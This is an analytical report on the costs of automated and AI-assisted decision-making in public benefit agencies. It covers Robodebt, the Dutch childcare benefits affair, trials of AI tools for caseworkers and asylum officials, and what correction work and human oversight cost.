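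Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. It covered payments going back to the financial year 2010-11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The department compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records.

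A mismatch between the two income figures did not prove a debt, because the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Staff had to look at payslips or ask the employer to find that out. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not, rule-based software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These rates are invented.) A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year and claims nothing. She then stops working, correctly reports no earnings and receives A$600 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be:

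600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming for the same 13 fortnights would owe A$5,200. Their annual tax figures are identical, so only fortnightly evidence can distinguish the two cases.

Averaging can also miss real debts. A person who earned A$400 every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe A$100 for each of those fortnights, but their average income of A$200 a fortnight would not reduce the benefit.

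Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This assumption is wrong for many people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

### What Robodebt saved and what it cost

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

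| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings forecast | 4,700 |
| Savings achieved | 406 |
| Cost of running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |
| Debts raised without a valid basis | 1,730 |
| Money collected on those debts | 752 |
| Compensation in the first settlement | 112 |
| Budget of the royal commission | 30 |

AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports both the forecast and the achieved savings. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a smaller forecast, A$1.5 billion over five years, for the package of measures that included the scheme. The larger forecast probably includes the later budgets in which the government expanded the scheme. The savings achieved were 9 percent of the larger forecast and 27 percent of the smaller one.

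In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister read out the royal commission's cost figures. The A$971 million figure combines the costs of implementing, administering, suspending and winding back the scheme. It does not separate out the cost of rework by the staff who reviewed debts and arranged refunds.

*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. Correcting all 433,000 cases would have taken roughly the equivalent of 290 full-time staff for a year at one hour per case, or about 1,440 at five hours per case.

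Repayments are easy to count twice. The government and the victims reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion in 2020, but most of that consisted of refunds and cancelled debts, money to which the government was never entitled. The compensation was a new expense. Money magazine lists the compensation and the inquiry's budget separately, which suggests that the commission's total excludes them. If so, adding them to the net cost gives about A$707 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which would bring the sum to nearly A$1.2 billion.

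An account from early 2019 would have looked much better, because it could have counted the money already collected as a gain and would have included no costs for refunds, compensation or an inquiry.

These figures exclude the hours that recipients spent looking for old payslips. Some recipients also needed help from others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government's next review of funding for legal aid commissions and community legal centres take account of their work during the scheme. It also called for more face-to-face support and more social workers, so it expected a sound service to need more human assistance than Robodebt had offered.

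### What was automated in the Dutch benefits affair

Dutch childcare benefit pays part of a family's childcare costs in advance, and the authorities settle the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score based partly on nationality. Staff then examined the applications with high scores, and officials decided whether to stop or reclaim the money.

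The harshest treatment of parents came from human policy. Dutch officials treated whole groups of parents as suspected fraudsters, and often demanded a full year's childcare benefit back because of a small shortfall or a missing document. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000, and the parent could prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportional correction would be about €400, but under the all-or-nothing rule the parent owed €10,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Officials also wrongly accused some parents of intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a personal payment plan.

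The affair is therefore weak evidence about decisions that software makes alone, but better evidence of how much human work it takes to correct large numbers of decisions made under one harsh rule, whether software or staff apply it.

### The staff of the recovery operation

The Dutch government set up a recovery agency, UHT, to assess every parent who came forward. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of the lower house's questions and the state secretary's answers, gives UHT's staffing at the end of each January.

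| January | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 420 |
| 2022 | 1,092 |
| 2023 | 1,460 |
| 2024 | 2,122 |
| 2025 | 2,320 |
| 2026 | 1,562 |

In March 2026 the agency had 1,593 full-time equivalents. If staffing changed steadily between the dates in the table, the agency used about 8,000 years of full-time work in five years, or 12 million hours at 1,500 hours a year. It had completed full assessments for nearly 70,000 parents, so it spent about 170 hours per parent. That figure includes work on objections, appeals, and payments to more than 115,000 children and to former partners.

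By the end of 2025 the agency had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and had assessed more than 25,000 others whom it did not recognise. An agency that does not know which of its old decisions were wrong also has to review many that were right, so the cost of rework depends on both groups.

The 170 hours leave out much of the work. Municipalities help families with housing, debts, health and employment, and had drawn up 23,675 support plans by the end of 2024. By January 2026, about 19,400 parents had a lawyer through a subsidised scheme. The courts had also spent time on the correction, with judges ordering the agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date. The agency missed that date in 14,083 cases.

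Parents can also claim for further losses, such as lost income. They can do this through SGH, a foundation whose staff listen to the parent's story and work out the damage. SGH needs about 120 full-time damage analysts to take on and complete 100 cases a week, or about 35 hours of analysts' time per case. Parents can instead use MijnHerstel, an online service where they enter their own losses and can expect an offer after about a month.

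Four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as the finance ministry's online service, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The ministry had hoped that more would use the online service. These parents have unusual reasons to distrust a government website, so other users might choose differently. Still, an agency that plans to correct errors through self-service should not assume that the people harmed will use it.

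### What the Dutch correction costs

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and by early 2026 the government had budgeted a total of €11.3 billion for it. In October, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the budget at close to €12 billion.

Most of this money goes to families. The government has reserved about 25 percent (€1.1 billion) of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onwards for running the schemes. If the same share applied to the money already spent, administration would cost about €2.8 billion over the whole operation, though the share in earlier years may have been different.

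The amount paid to families also reflects political choices. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000, even if the original loss was smaller, and about 60 percent received exactly that after the full assessment. The average was about €40,400. A country that refunded only the wrongly reclaimed money would spend less on the same number of errors, so the total budget is a poor measure of the original mistakes. Staff hours measure the human work better, although generous schemes also need staff.

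A fair comparison with the original cost of administering childcare benefit would have to separate out the costs it shares with housing, healthcare and child allowances, which the same service pays. A rougher comparison uses the size of today's service, which will pay about €22 billion in 8.3 million allowances in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The recovery agency expects to need about €270 million that year, and its committee on objections almost €30 million. Together, these administrative costs equal about €36 for every allowance the ordinary service pays, including those unrelated to the affair.

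If the risk model had saved €50 million a year in checking costs from 2013 to 2019, an invented and probably generous figure, the total saving would be €350 million. The running costs of the correction in 2026 alone would use up most of that.

The operation began in 2020, and the government wants to compensate every parent by the end of 2027. That date looks doubtful, since Dagblad010 reported in September 2026 that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675.

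### What appeals can and cannot measure

Errors in automated refusals are particularly hard to measure because the applicant usually has to start the correction. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications, 800 of them wrongly. If 200 of those 800 applicants appeal and each successful appeal takes five hours, the agency records 1,000 hours of rework. The other 600 go without the benefit. If a clearer refusal letter leads 500 of the 800 to appeal, rework rises to 2,500 hours, although the software is no worse and more people get what they are owed.

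The share of decisions that an agency changes on appeal is a minimum error rate. In the Dutch scheme for paying off victims' private debts, people objected to 1,859 of 48,370 decisions, and 12 percent of completed objections succeeded at least in part. If the remaining objections succeed at the same rate, the scheme will correct about one decision in 220. The true error rate could be much higher if few people recognise a mistake or have the energy to object.

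A single appeal can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases raising significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. If an agency only pays the person who wins, it will have to deal with the same fault again in every later case. Counting appeals by their cause would help it notice such faults sooner.

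### Are these cases too extreme?

Robodebt and the Dutch affair are known because they failed. Benefit systems that work well don't prompt public inquiries, so these two cases cannot show how often automation leads to large-scale rework. Sweden's parental benefit system has run since 2014 without a known scandal, although weak checks on its decisions leave some doubt about how many errors it makes.

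People also make costly errors when software does not make the decisions. In the Dutch recovery operation, where algorithms only support staff, a quick first test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted as victims, about a third of all those recognised. The people who ran the test missed them despite knowing that the state had already wronged many of these families. The comparison with an ordinary service is imperfect, because the agency designed the test for speed and planned a second look.

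A caseworker who averaged the student's income by hand would also have arrived at A$5,200, but software repeats the error faster. When staff do the calculations, a wrong method spreads only as fast as they can apply it, and they may notice that the results make no sense. This protection is limited, since Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule for years. The commission called for better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, which suggests that their objections do not help much if managers ignore them.

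Comparing error rates would answer the objection better than more case histories. The simplest fair test would randomly assign similar applications to the software or to caseworkers, then have independent reviewers decide each one again with fresh evidence and without knowing which had decided it first. Without random assignment, the software would look more accurate than it is, because it usually gets the easy cases.

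The reviewers would need about 2,300 cases in each group to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 percent. Reviewing them all would take roughly 3,100 hours at 40 minutes a case. They should record both overpayments and underpayments, and the time needed to correct each. The agency could then follow both groups for several years to compare how many people appeal and how many succeed. If the software made fewer errors and they took less time to correct, the two scandals would not be representative of ordinary automation. A test of this size would still provide little evidence about rare failures that affect everyone at once.

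### Subtracting rework from a saving

An agency can include ordinary errors in its forecast with a short formula:

net saving = saving before rework − (number of decisions × error rate × cost of correcting one error)

The hypothetical benefit office described earlier automated 60,000 simple decisions and saved €2 million of staff time, or €1.5 million after paying for the system. This is a budget saving only if the office also cuts its spending. An hour of staff time costs €50. The table uses correction times of five hours, as assumed earlier, 35 hours for an SGH analyst and 170 hours for the Dutch recovery agency.

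| Error rate | 5 hours (€250) | 35 hours (€1,750) | 170 hours (€8,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €1.49 million | €1.40 million | €0.99 million |
| 1% | €1.35 million | €0.45 million | −€3.6 million |
| 2% | €1.20 million | −€0.6 million | −€8.7 million |
| Rate at which the saving is zero | 10% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

If corrections are quick, the office could get one decision in ten wrong and still break even. At the Dutch cost, about 180 errors a year would cancel the saving, not counting compensation. Most ordinary errors will be much closer to the left-hand column, because fixing a mistyped income figure doesn't take 170 hours. The cost rises when years pass, documents disappear and the wrong decision causes further debts. An agency can therefore protect its saving by correcting errors early as well as by making fewer of them.

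The table includes every automated error, so a comparison with caseworkers would have to subtract the rework that caseworkers' mistakes would have caused.

The formula works less well for a fault that affects many decisions together. Suppose the office has a 1 percent chance each year of introducing a faulty rule that produces the wrong decision in a fifth of the simple cases and stays in place for three years. The fault would cause 36,000 errors and cost €9 million to correct at €250 each, which is six years of savings. Because the fault is unlikely, its expected cost is only €90,000 a year. This average can make the risk look harmless to a department that could not pay the €9 million.

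If reviewers found the fault after three months, it would affect 3,000 cases and cost €750,000. The expected cost would then fall from €90,000 to €7,500 a year. Checking the random sample of 1,000 decisions suggested earlier, spread over the year, would cost about €33,500. In this example, the sample is worth its cost even if it finds nothing in most years.

Official forecasts do not always include such costs. Cunéo and colleagues found that France's method for assessing digital projects does not account for indirect costs or the life cycle of AI systems, and that AI projects often cost more than forecast. The royal commission recommended that Australian agencies document the assumptions and data behind expected savings from compliance measures and give them to the finance department to test. For an automated system, those assumptions should include the error rate, the hours needed for each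 correction and the time needed to discover a fault.

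## Forecasts and trials of AI tools for public staff

The savings in the example above came from a rule-based system that decides simple cases on its own. Newer AI tools mostly help staff do their work. Governments expect these tools to save billions. That expectation depends on three claims that need different evidence: that AI can do a task, that staff who use it finish sooner, and that the agency can then manage with fewer people.

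### How forecasters count automatable work

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the UK central government's work with the public could be automated. The research came mainly from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The researchers listed 377 services with about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these came from one service, which lets people check whether a vehicle is taxed. Only 201 services required an official decision, and these handled about 143 million transactions.

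The researchers read each service's public web pages and inferred which tasks, from an international list of 193, staff would have to do. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least three-quarters of its tasks were routine, such as filing a document or verifying an entry. These services handled 84 percent of the 143 million transactions.

Straub and colleagues did not measure how long any of these tasks took. They assumed that AI would save one minute on each highly automatable transaction:

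143 million × 0.84 × 1 minute ÷ 60 ≈ 2.0 million hours

That is about 1,200 years of full-time work, or 0.24 percent of the working time of the UK's roughly 500,000 civil servants. To free 5 percent of their time, AI would have to save 21 minutes per transaction, and many transactions may not take that long. The researchers also had no data on how much of the work software already did. They rated all the services of the two driving agencies as automatable, but if a rule-based system already processes a form, there is little staff time left to save.

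The one-minute saving was an illustration, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. The UK's Government Digital Service has since produced a much larger forecast. It used a language model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score how far current AI tools could automate or assist with each one. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* puts the potential gain at £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from lower costs and £5.2 billion from higher productivity.

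The published figures are inconsistent. The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which values an hour at £1,000. It also gives the £1.1 billion as 5.3 percent of estimated salary spending. Total salaries must therefore be about £21 billion, and £5.2 billion is a quarter of that. A quarter of the working time of 500,000 people is about 210 million hours, about 40 times the published number. The published number of hours is probably wrong, in which case the forecast assumes that AI can free a quarter of civil servants' time. In a trial that the framework also cites, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of their time. Newer tools may well save more, but they would have to save about four times as much to match the forecast.

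Cunéo and colleagues estimated how exposed the jobs of French public employees are to AI. They used scores from the International Labour Organization, which had AI rate 30,000 tasks from 0 (a person has to do it) to 1 (software can do it alone). They found that 20 percent of the employees, or 1.13 million people, work in jobs significantly exposed to AI. These include payroll staff, secretaries and tax inspectors. About 13 percent of all public employees are in the two most exposed groups.

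The inspectors stress that exposure does not predict productivity gains. A task score of 0.5 does not mean the task will take half as long. Most teachers, for example, count as unexposed because they spend their time with pupils, although AI might help them with marking or preparing lessons. Conversely, someone whose tasks are all exposed may save little time if each result needs careful checking.

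### Caseworkers with and without an AI tool

To find out how much time a tool saves, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, did this with unemployment claims in Colorado. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested caseworkers who advise people on benefits at non-profits in Los Angeles. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that British officials used on live asylum cases.

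| | Colorado: drafting questions | Los Angeles: benefit rules | UK asylum: interview summaries | UK asylum: policy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 adjudicators | 94 with AI, 31 without | 60, then 45 with AI; 15 without | 50 with AI, 30 without |
| Work | 788 drafts on 200 past claims | 45 test questions each | 429 live cases | 484 live cases |
| Random assignment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
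| Time saved | 4 seconds per draft | 1 second per question | 23 minutes per case | 37 minutes per case |
| Quality | No clear difference | 70% correct with AI, 49% without | Similar | Similar |

In Colorado, adjudicators often have to question the claimant or the former employer before deciding whether the claimant left a job for a valid reason. The AI tool suggested topics and drafted questions. Adjudicators alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the researchers gave each claim to two adjudicators with the tool and two without. This design separates the tool's effect from differences between claims and between adjudicators.

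The AI drafting tool saved adjudicators four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped them finish some quick cases faster, but in complex cases they spent the saved time on editing. They sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time. All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half believed it saved them time. A survey of users alone would therefore have given much too favourable a result.

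Adjudicators who followed up on a claim asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. That is 13 percent more questions for claimants and employers to answer, and the work shifted to them would not appear in the agency's hours. The extra questions might spare people a second round, but the trial did not measure that.

A before-and-after comparison without a control group might also have misled the agency into crediting the tool for better questions. In 54 percent of comparisons, quality reviewers who did not know where the drafts came from preferred the AI's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent. They preferred the originals in 31 percent. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 to 26 percent. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had more time than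 usual or taken more care because they knew that someone would review their work.

Eight people are a small sample, and the agency chose them. The researchers also needed a model that could run on the agency's own servers, so they adapted a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, which is far weaker than today's best models. A better model's output would probably need less editing, though an adjudicator would still have to read the claim to judge whether the questions were right.

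### More accurate answers in the same time

Simulated chatbot suggestions made the caseworkers in Los Angeles more accurate but did not save them time. Gosciak and colleagues wrote difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits, based on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. The control group answered unaided, while everyone else saw a suggested answer beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be right. Caseworkers answered 57 percent of the questions correctly with the weakest chatbots, whose suggestions were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, and 76 percent with the best ones, whose suggestions were right at least 96 percent of the time.

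Both groups took just under 40 seconds per question. In real work, a caseworker would also have to type the question and perhaps rephrase it, so the experiment probably understates how long it takes to use the tool. But a correct answer can save work later if it prevents a wrong application or an appeal.

Wrong suggestions did real harm, especially on easy questions. On the four easy questions where some people saw a wrong suggestion, 75 percent of unaided answers were correct. The share was 85 percent with a correct suggestion and 30 percent with a wrong one. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, the chatbot improves accuracy on these questions only if

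85p + 30(1 − p) > 75

so it has to be right more than about 82 percent of the time. On the hard questions, where only 22 percent of unaided answers were correct, the same calculation shows that a chatbot helps even if it is right only one time in six. A tool can therefore raise overall accuracy while causing new errors in cases that staff used to get right. An agency that measures only the average would not notice them.

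The chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It got 76 percent right on a smaller set that it had to answer in its own words. Newer models may do much better, but the results remain useful for judging them because the researchers varied accuracy up to 100 percent.

Even an excellent tool saves little time if people rarely use it. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of the same chatbot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. If every answer had saved ten minutes, the average user would have saved ten minutes a week. The evidence on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive.

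### Larger savings in asylum cases

Time savings were much larger in the British asylum pilots, but the study design was weaker. The Home Office chose units that were available to take part instead of assigning staff at random, and decision-makers logged their own times. Those with AI summaries spent 32 percent less time reviewing interview transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 to 49 minutes. The search tool for policy on applicants' home countries saved 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when writing the decision.

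Such savings are plausible because a transcript can be 50 pages or longer, and staff who return to a case after several weeks need to refresh their memory. If the two tools together saved an hour per case, the Home Office would free the equivalent of one full-time employee for every 1,500 cases.

But the 23 minutes saved on transcripts leave out some of the work. Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and they removed 9 percent because of errors or missing information. The Home Office did not subtract the specialists' time from the saving. If each check took ten minutes, the net saving per summary would be:

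0.91 × 23 − 10 ≈ 11 minutes

That is less than half the reported figure. Without these checks, decision-makers would have to notice the faulty summaries themselves. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some decision-makers said this was why they saved little time.

The Home Office concluded that it needed a larger sample and the full costs of deployment to judge value for money. By November 2025 it had given all asylum decision-makers access to the search tool and planned to roll out the summaries fully in the new year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025).

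Mistakes in these summaries could also cause rework. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider rather than just organising existing sources, and this could allow applicants to challenge decisions in which officials used the tools. Even a few successful challenges could take many hours, none of which would appear in a pilot lasting two or three months.

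### Replies in three days instead of 19

Some agencies report how much sooner users get a reply, which is a different measure from staff time. Since late 2023, a generative AI tool has helped French officials answer users' comments about public services. It suggests a reply, which the official can edit before sending, and the user is told that AI helped write it. Cunéo and colleagues report that the average response time fell from 19 days to three. With the tool, 68 percent of users found the reply useful, compared with 57 percent without it.

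This is a clear improvement for users, but officials may still do more than a sixth of the work they did before, because most of the 19 days was probably waiting time. Suppose an office receives 100 comments a day and has 1,900 waiting, so each comment waits 19 days. If a tool lets the same staff answer 110 a day, the queue falls by ten a day and reaches 300 after 160 working days. The wait is then about three days, although each official has become only 10 percent more productive. To find out how much work the French tool saves, officials would have to record the time they spend on each reply.

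For some narrow tasks, the saving in staff time is much easier to see. The French foreign ministry reports that automatic transcription saves three hours of typing for every hour of recording. In the UK, a tool called Extract cut the time to process a planning application from one or two hours to three minutes. These figures come from administrations that use the tools, and there was no comparison group. But a person who no longer has to type out a recording has almost certainly saved time, even after correcting some names. How much an agency gains depends on how many recordings it makes.

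### More checking and more responsibility

Some researchers expect AI tools to add to the workload of public staff. In *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Shorey (2025) argues that jobs often become more complicated instead of disappearing. Staff have to answer the harder questions, often from people a chatbot has already frustrated, and correct the software's mistakes. City guidelines often tell employees to check everything AI produces, which can leave them responsible for errors in a product their employer chose.

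AI translations can be difficult for staff to check. An employee who speaks no Somali, for example, cannot check a letter that AI wrote in Somali. Either mistakes go unnoticed or the agency still has to pay someone who knows the language to read the letter.

Shorey relies mostly on news reports, public documents and earlier research, and includes few measurements of how government staff spend their time. Shorey cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, though many of them may have saved more time in other ways. Shorey also cites an Australian government test in which people summarised documents better than AI on every criterion, but models have improved so much since then that the test is no longer a good guide to how they perform.

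Staff in the Colorado and Los Angeles trials took about as long with the AI tool as without it, so the randomised trials do not suggest that AI usually slows people down. AI can also make checking faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed debt lawsuits in which the defendant had not responded, to see whether each case met the legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they took over 25 percent less time per requirement and were 6 percent more accurate. The assistant supplied citations, which may explain part of the gain, since checking a cited passage is much faster than searching a whole file.

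Inexperienced staff may benefit most. The UK framework cites research on customer service agents in which an AI tool raised the number of enquiries handled per hour by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among low-skilled agents, with a minimal increase among the most skilled. The pattern was similar in Colorado, where two adjudicators had written weaker questions than their colleagues before using the tool there. Both said that it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions they wrote with it. An agency that has just hired many new caseworkers, as Försäkringskassan did in 2025, might therefore gain more than the average.

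Shorey's concern about responsibility has better support. In Los Angeles, caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). They said they followed its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and how often they agreed did not depend noticeably on its quality. An agency that makes such staff responsible for catching the chatbot's errors gives them a task they cannot do reliably.

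The Colorado adjudicators were better at checking the AI's work than the Los Angeles caseworkers. Reviewers clearly preferred the drafts that adjudicators had edited to the AI's unedited ones. The adjudicators specialised in unemployment claims, while the caseworkers have to know a dozen or more programmes. Human checking probably works best when the checker could have done the task well without the tool, but these are also the people the tool helps least.

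People can also reject good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers still got 35 percent of the hard questions wrong. The chatbot alone would have done better on this test, but that doesn't show that an agency could do without caseworkers, because the questions already contained the relevant facts about each client. In an actual interview, someone has to find out that a client's brother sometimes gives her cash before anyone can ask how to report it.

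### What human oversight costs

Few published estimates show what it costs to have people supervise AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use. At €50 an hour, €8,000 pays for 160 hours, or about a tenth of a full-time equivalent.

That may be enough for a system that a small office uses occasionally, but it is very little for a large benefit agency. The invented office described earlier has 40,000 hard cases a year. If someone spent 160 hours checking an AI tool's work on all of them, each case would get about 14 seconds.

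If the office introduced AI summaries that saved caseworkers ten minutes per case, the freed time would be worth about €333,000 a year. Spending four minutes checking each summary would cost about €133,000, almost 17 times the Commission's upper estimate. The tool would still save time overall, but the checks would use up 40 percent of the gross saving. Checking only one summary in ten would reduce the cost to about €13,000, but most of the faulty summaries would reach caseworkers unchecked.

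Checking could cost less if software chose the right cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026) simulates this for the American food benefit, with AI flagging cases for staff to review. Such simulations cannot establish how real reviewers would respond to the flags. Reviewers who trusted the software too much might look less carefully at unflagged cases.

### Fewer staff or different work

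It is hard to find clear examples of a public agency cutting caseworkers' posts because an AI tool had freed their time. The UK framework treats job cuts as an extreme case, such as closing a call centre after introducing a chatbot. Its usual method multiplies the time saved by average salaries, which gives the value of the freed time rather than a budget saving.

Posts seldom disappear, partly because the savings are spread thinly. On paper, the Copilot trial freed the equivalent of 1,130 full-time staff, but that total combined small savings from many people. If everyone in a team of 17 saves 26 minutes a day, the team gains roughly one person's time. Its manager can leave a post empty when someone retires only if the other 16 can take over that person's work. Where there is a backlog, the extra time may go into reducing it.

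Managers may also prefer to use the saved time for other work. The management centre of Haute-Savoie in eastern France checks 30,000 to 40,000 personnel decisions by local authorities each year. After the centre introduced an AI tool that examines the documents first, the team gained 20 percent of its working time, which it spent advising the authorities. Cunéo and colleagues report that fewer people left the team. Lower turnover could save money on recruitment and training even though the number of posts did not fall.

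Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity network, cut the annual cost of one service from £500,000 to under £30,000 with an AI system, according to the *Digital and Data Benefits framework*. Users' wait fell from 24 hours to less than a minute. But the charity presumably still pays its advisers, who moved from the contact centre to other frontline work, so its total spending may have fallen by much less than £470,000. The move may also have made personal advice easier to get.

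An agency can save money more easily on work it buys from outside because it can, for example, book fewer hours from an interpreter without cutting anyone's job. San José in California began using AI to translate public meetings into almost 50 languages, where it had previously hired interpreters for three. A city clerk told reporters that this also reduced yearly costs, as Shorey describes. Nearby San Francisco declined to use such tools because it considered them too prone to mistakes.

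The US federal government cut staff before introducing much of the AI that was supposed to help. Shorey writes that agencies announced "AI-first" strategies after a hiring freeze and the departure of 23,000 workers through buyouts, dismissals and resignations in early 2025. The smaller workforce is therefore not evidence that AI had reduced the need for those workers. HMRC had also cut staff first, ten years earlier.

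### Costs that MAREVA leaves out

An agency needs to compare any saving with the full cost of the tool. MAREVA 2, France's standard method for large digital projects, is poorly suited to this. It dates from 2007 and, despite later updates, leaves out the life cycle of an AI system, the cost of expanding it, repeated rounds of testing and the support that staff need to start using it. Cunéo and colleagues consider this support essential if staff are to keep using the tool.

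An assessment that included only the contract would make almost any AI assistant look worthwhile, because the omitted costs can be far larger. One French government contract for an AI assistant costs around €300,000 a year for the equivalent of 10,000 active users, or €30 each. If staff time costs €50 an hour, a user would repay that by saving 36 minutes a year. But a seven-hour training day for the same person costs €350, almost twelve times the annual contract cost per user. If the user also spends five minutes a day checking the assistant's output, that takes about 18 hours over 220 working days and costs more than €900.

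Other costs depend on the data, since hosting that meets France's strictest security standard often adds 20 to 40 percent. The agency also has to keep paying for computing as long as people use the system. The inspectors cite failure rates of 70 to 95 percent for AI pilots in companies and foreign administrations, although they note that such pilots are cheap and started without much selection. If three pilots in four fail and all cost the same, the successful one has to earn back the cost of all four.

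MAREVA 2 can also undervalue a good project, because it counts only staff savings and shorter deadlines as benefits. For the French reply tool, it would count the fall from 19 days to three but not the larger share of users who found the answer useful. It would show almost no benefit in Los Angeles, where caseworkers gave many more correct answers in the same time.

Cunéo and colleagues found that companies usually wait one to four years for a return on AI, because they first have to reorganise their work and train people. An agency that evaluated its tool after six months would therefore count most of the training but only a small part of the benefit.
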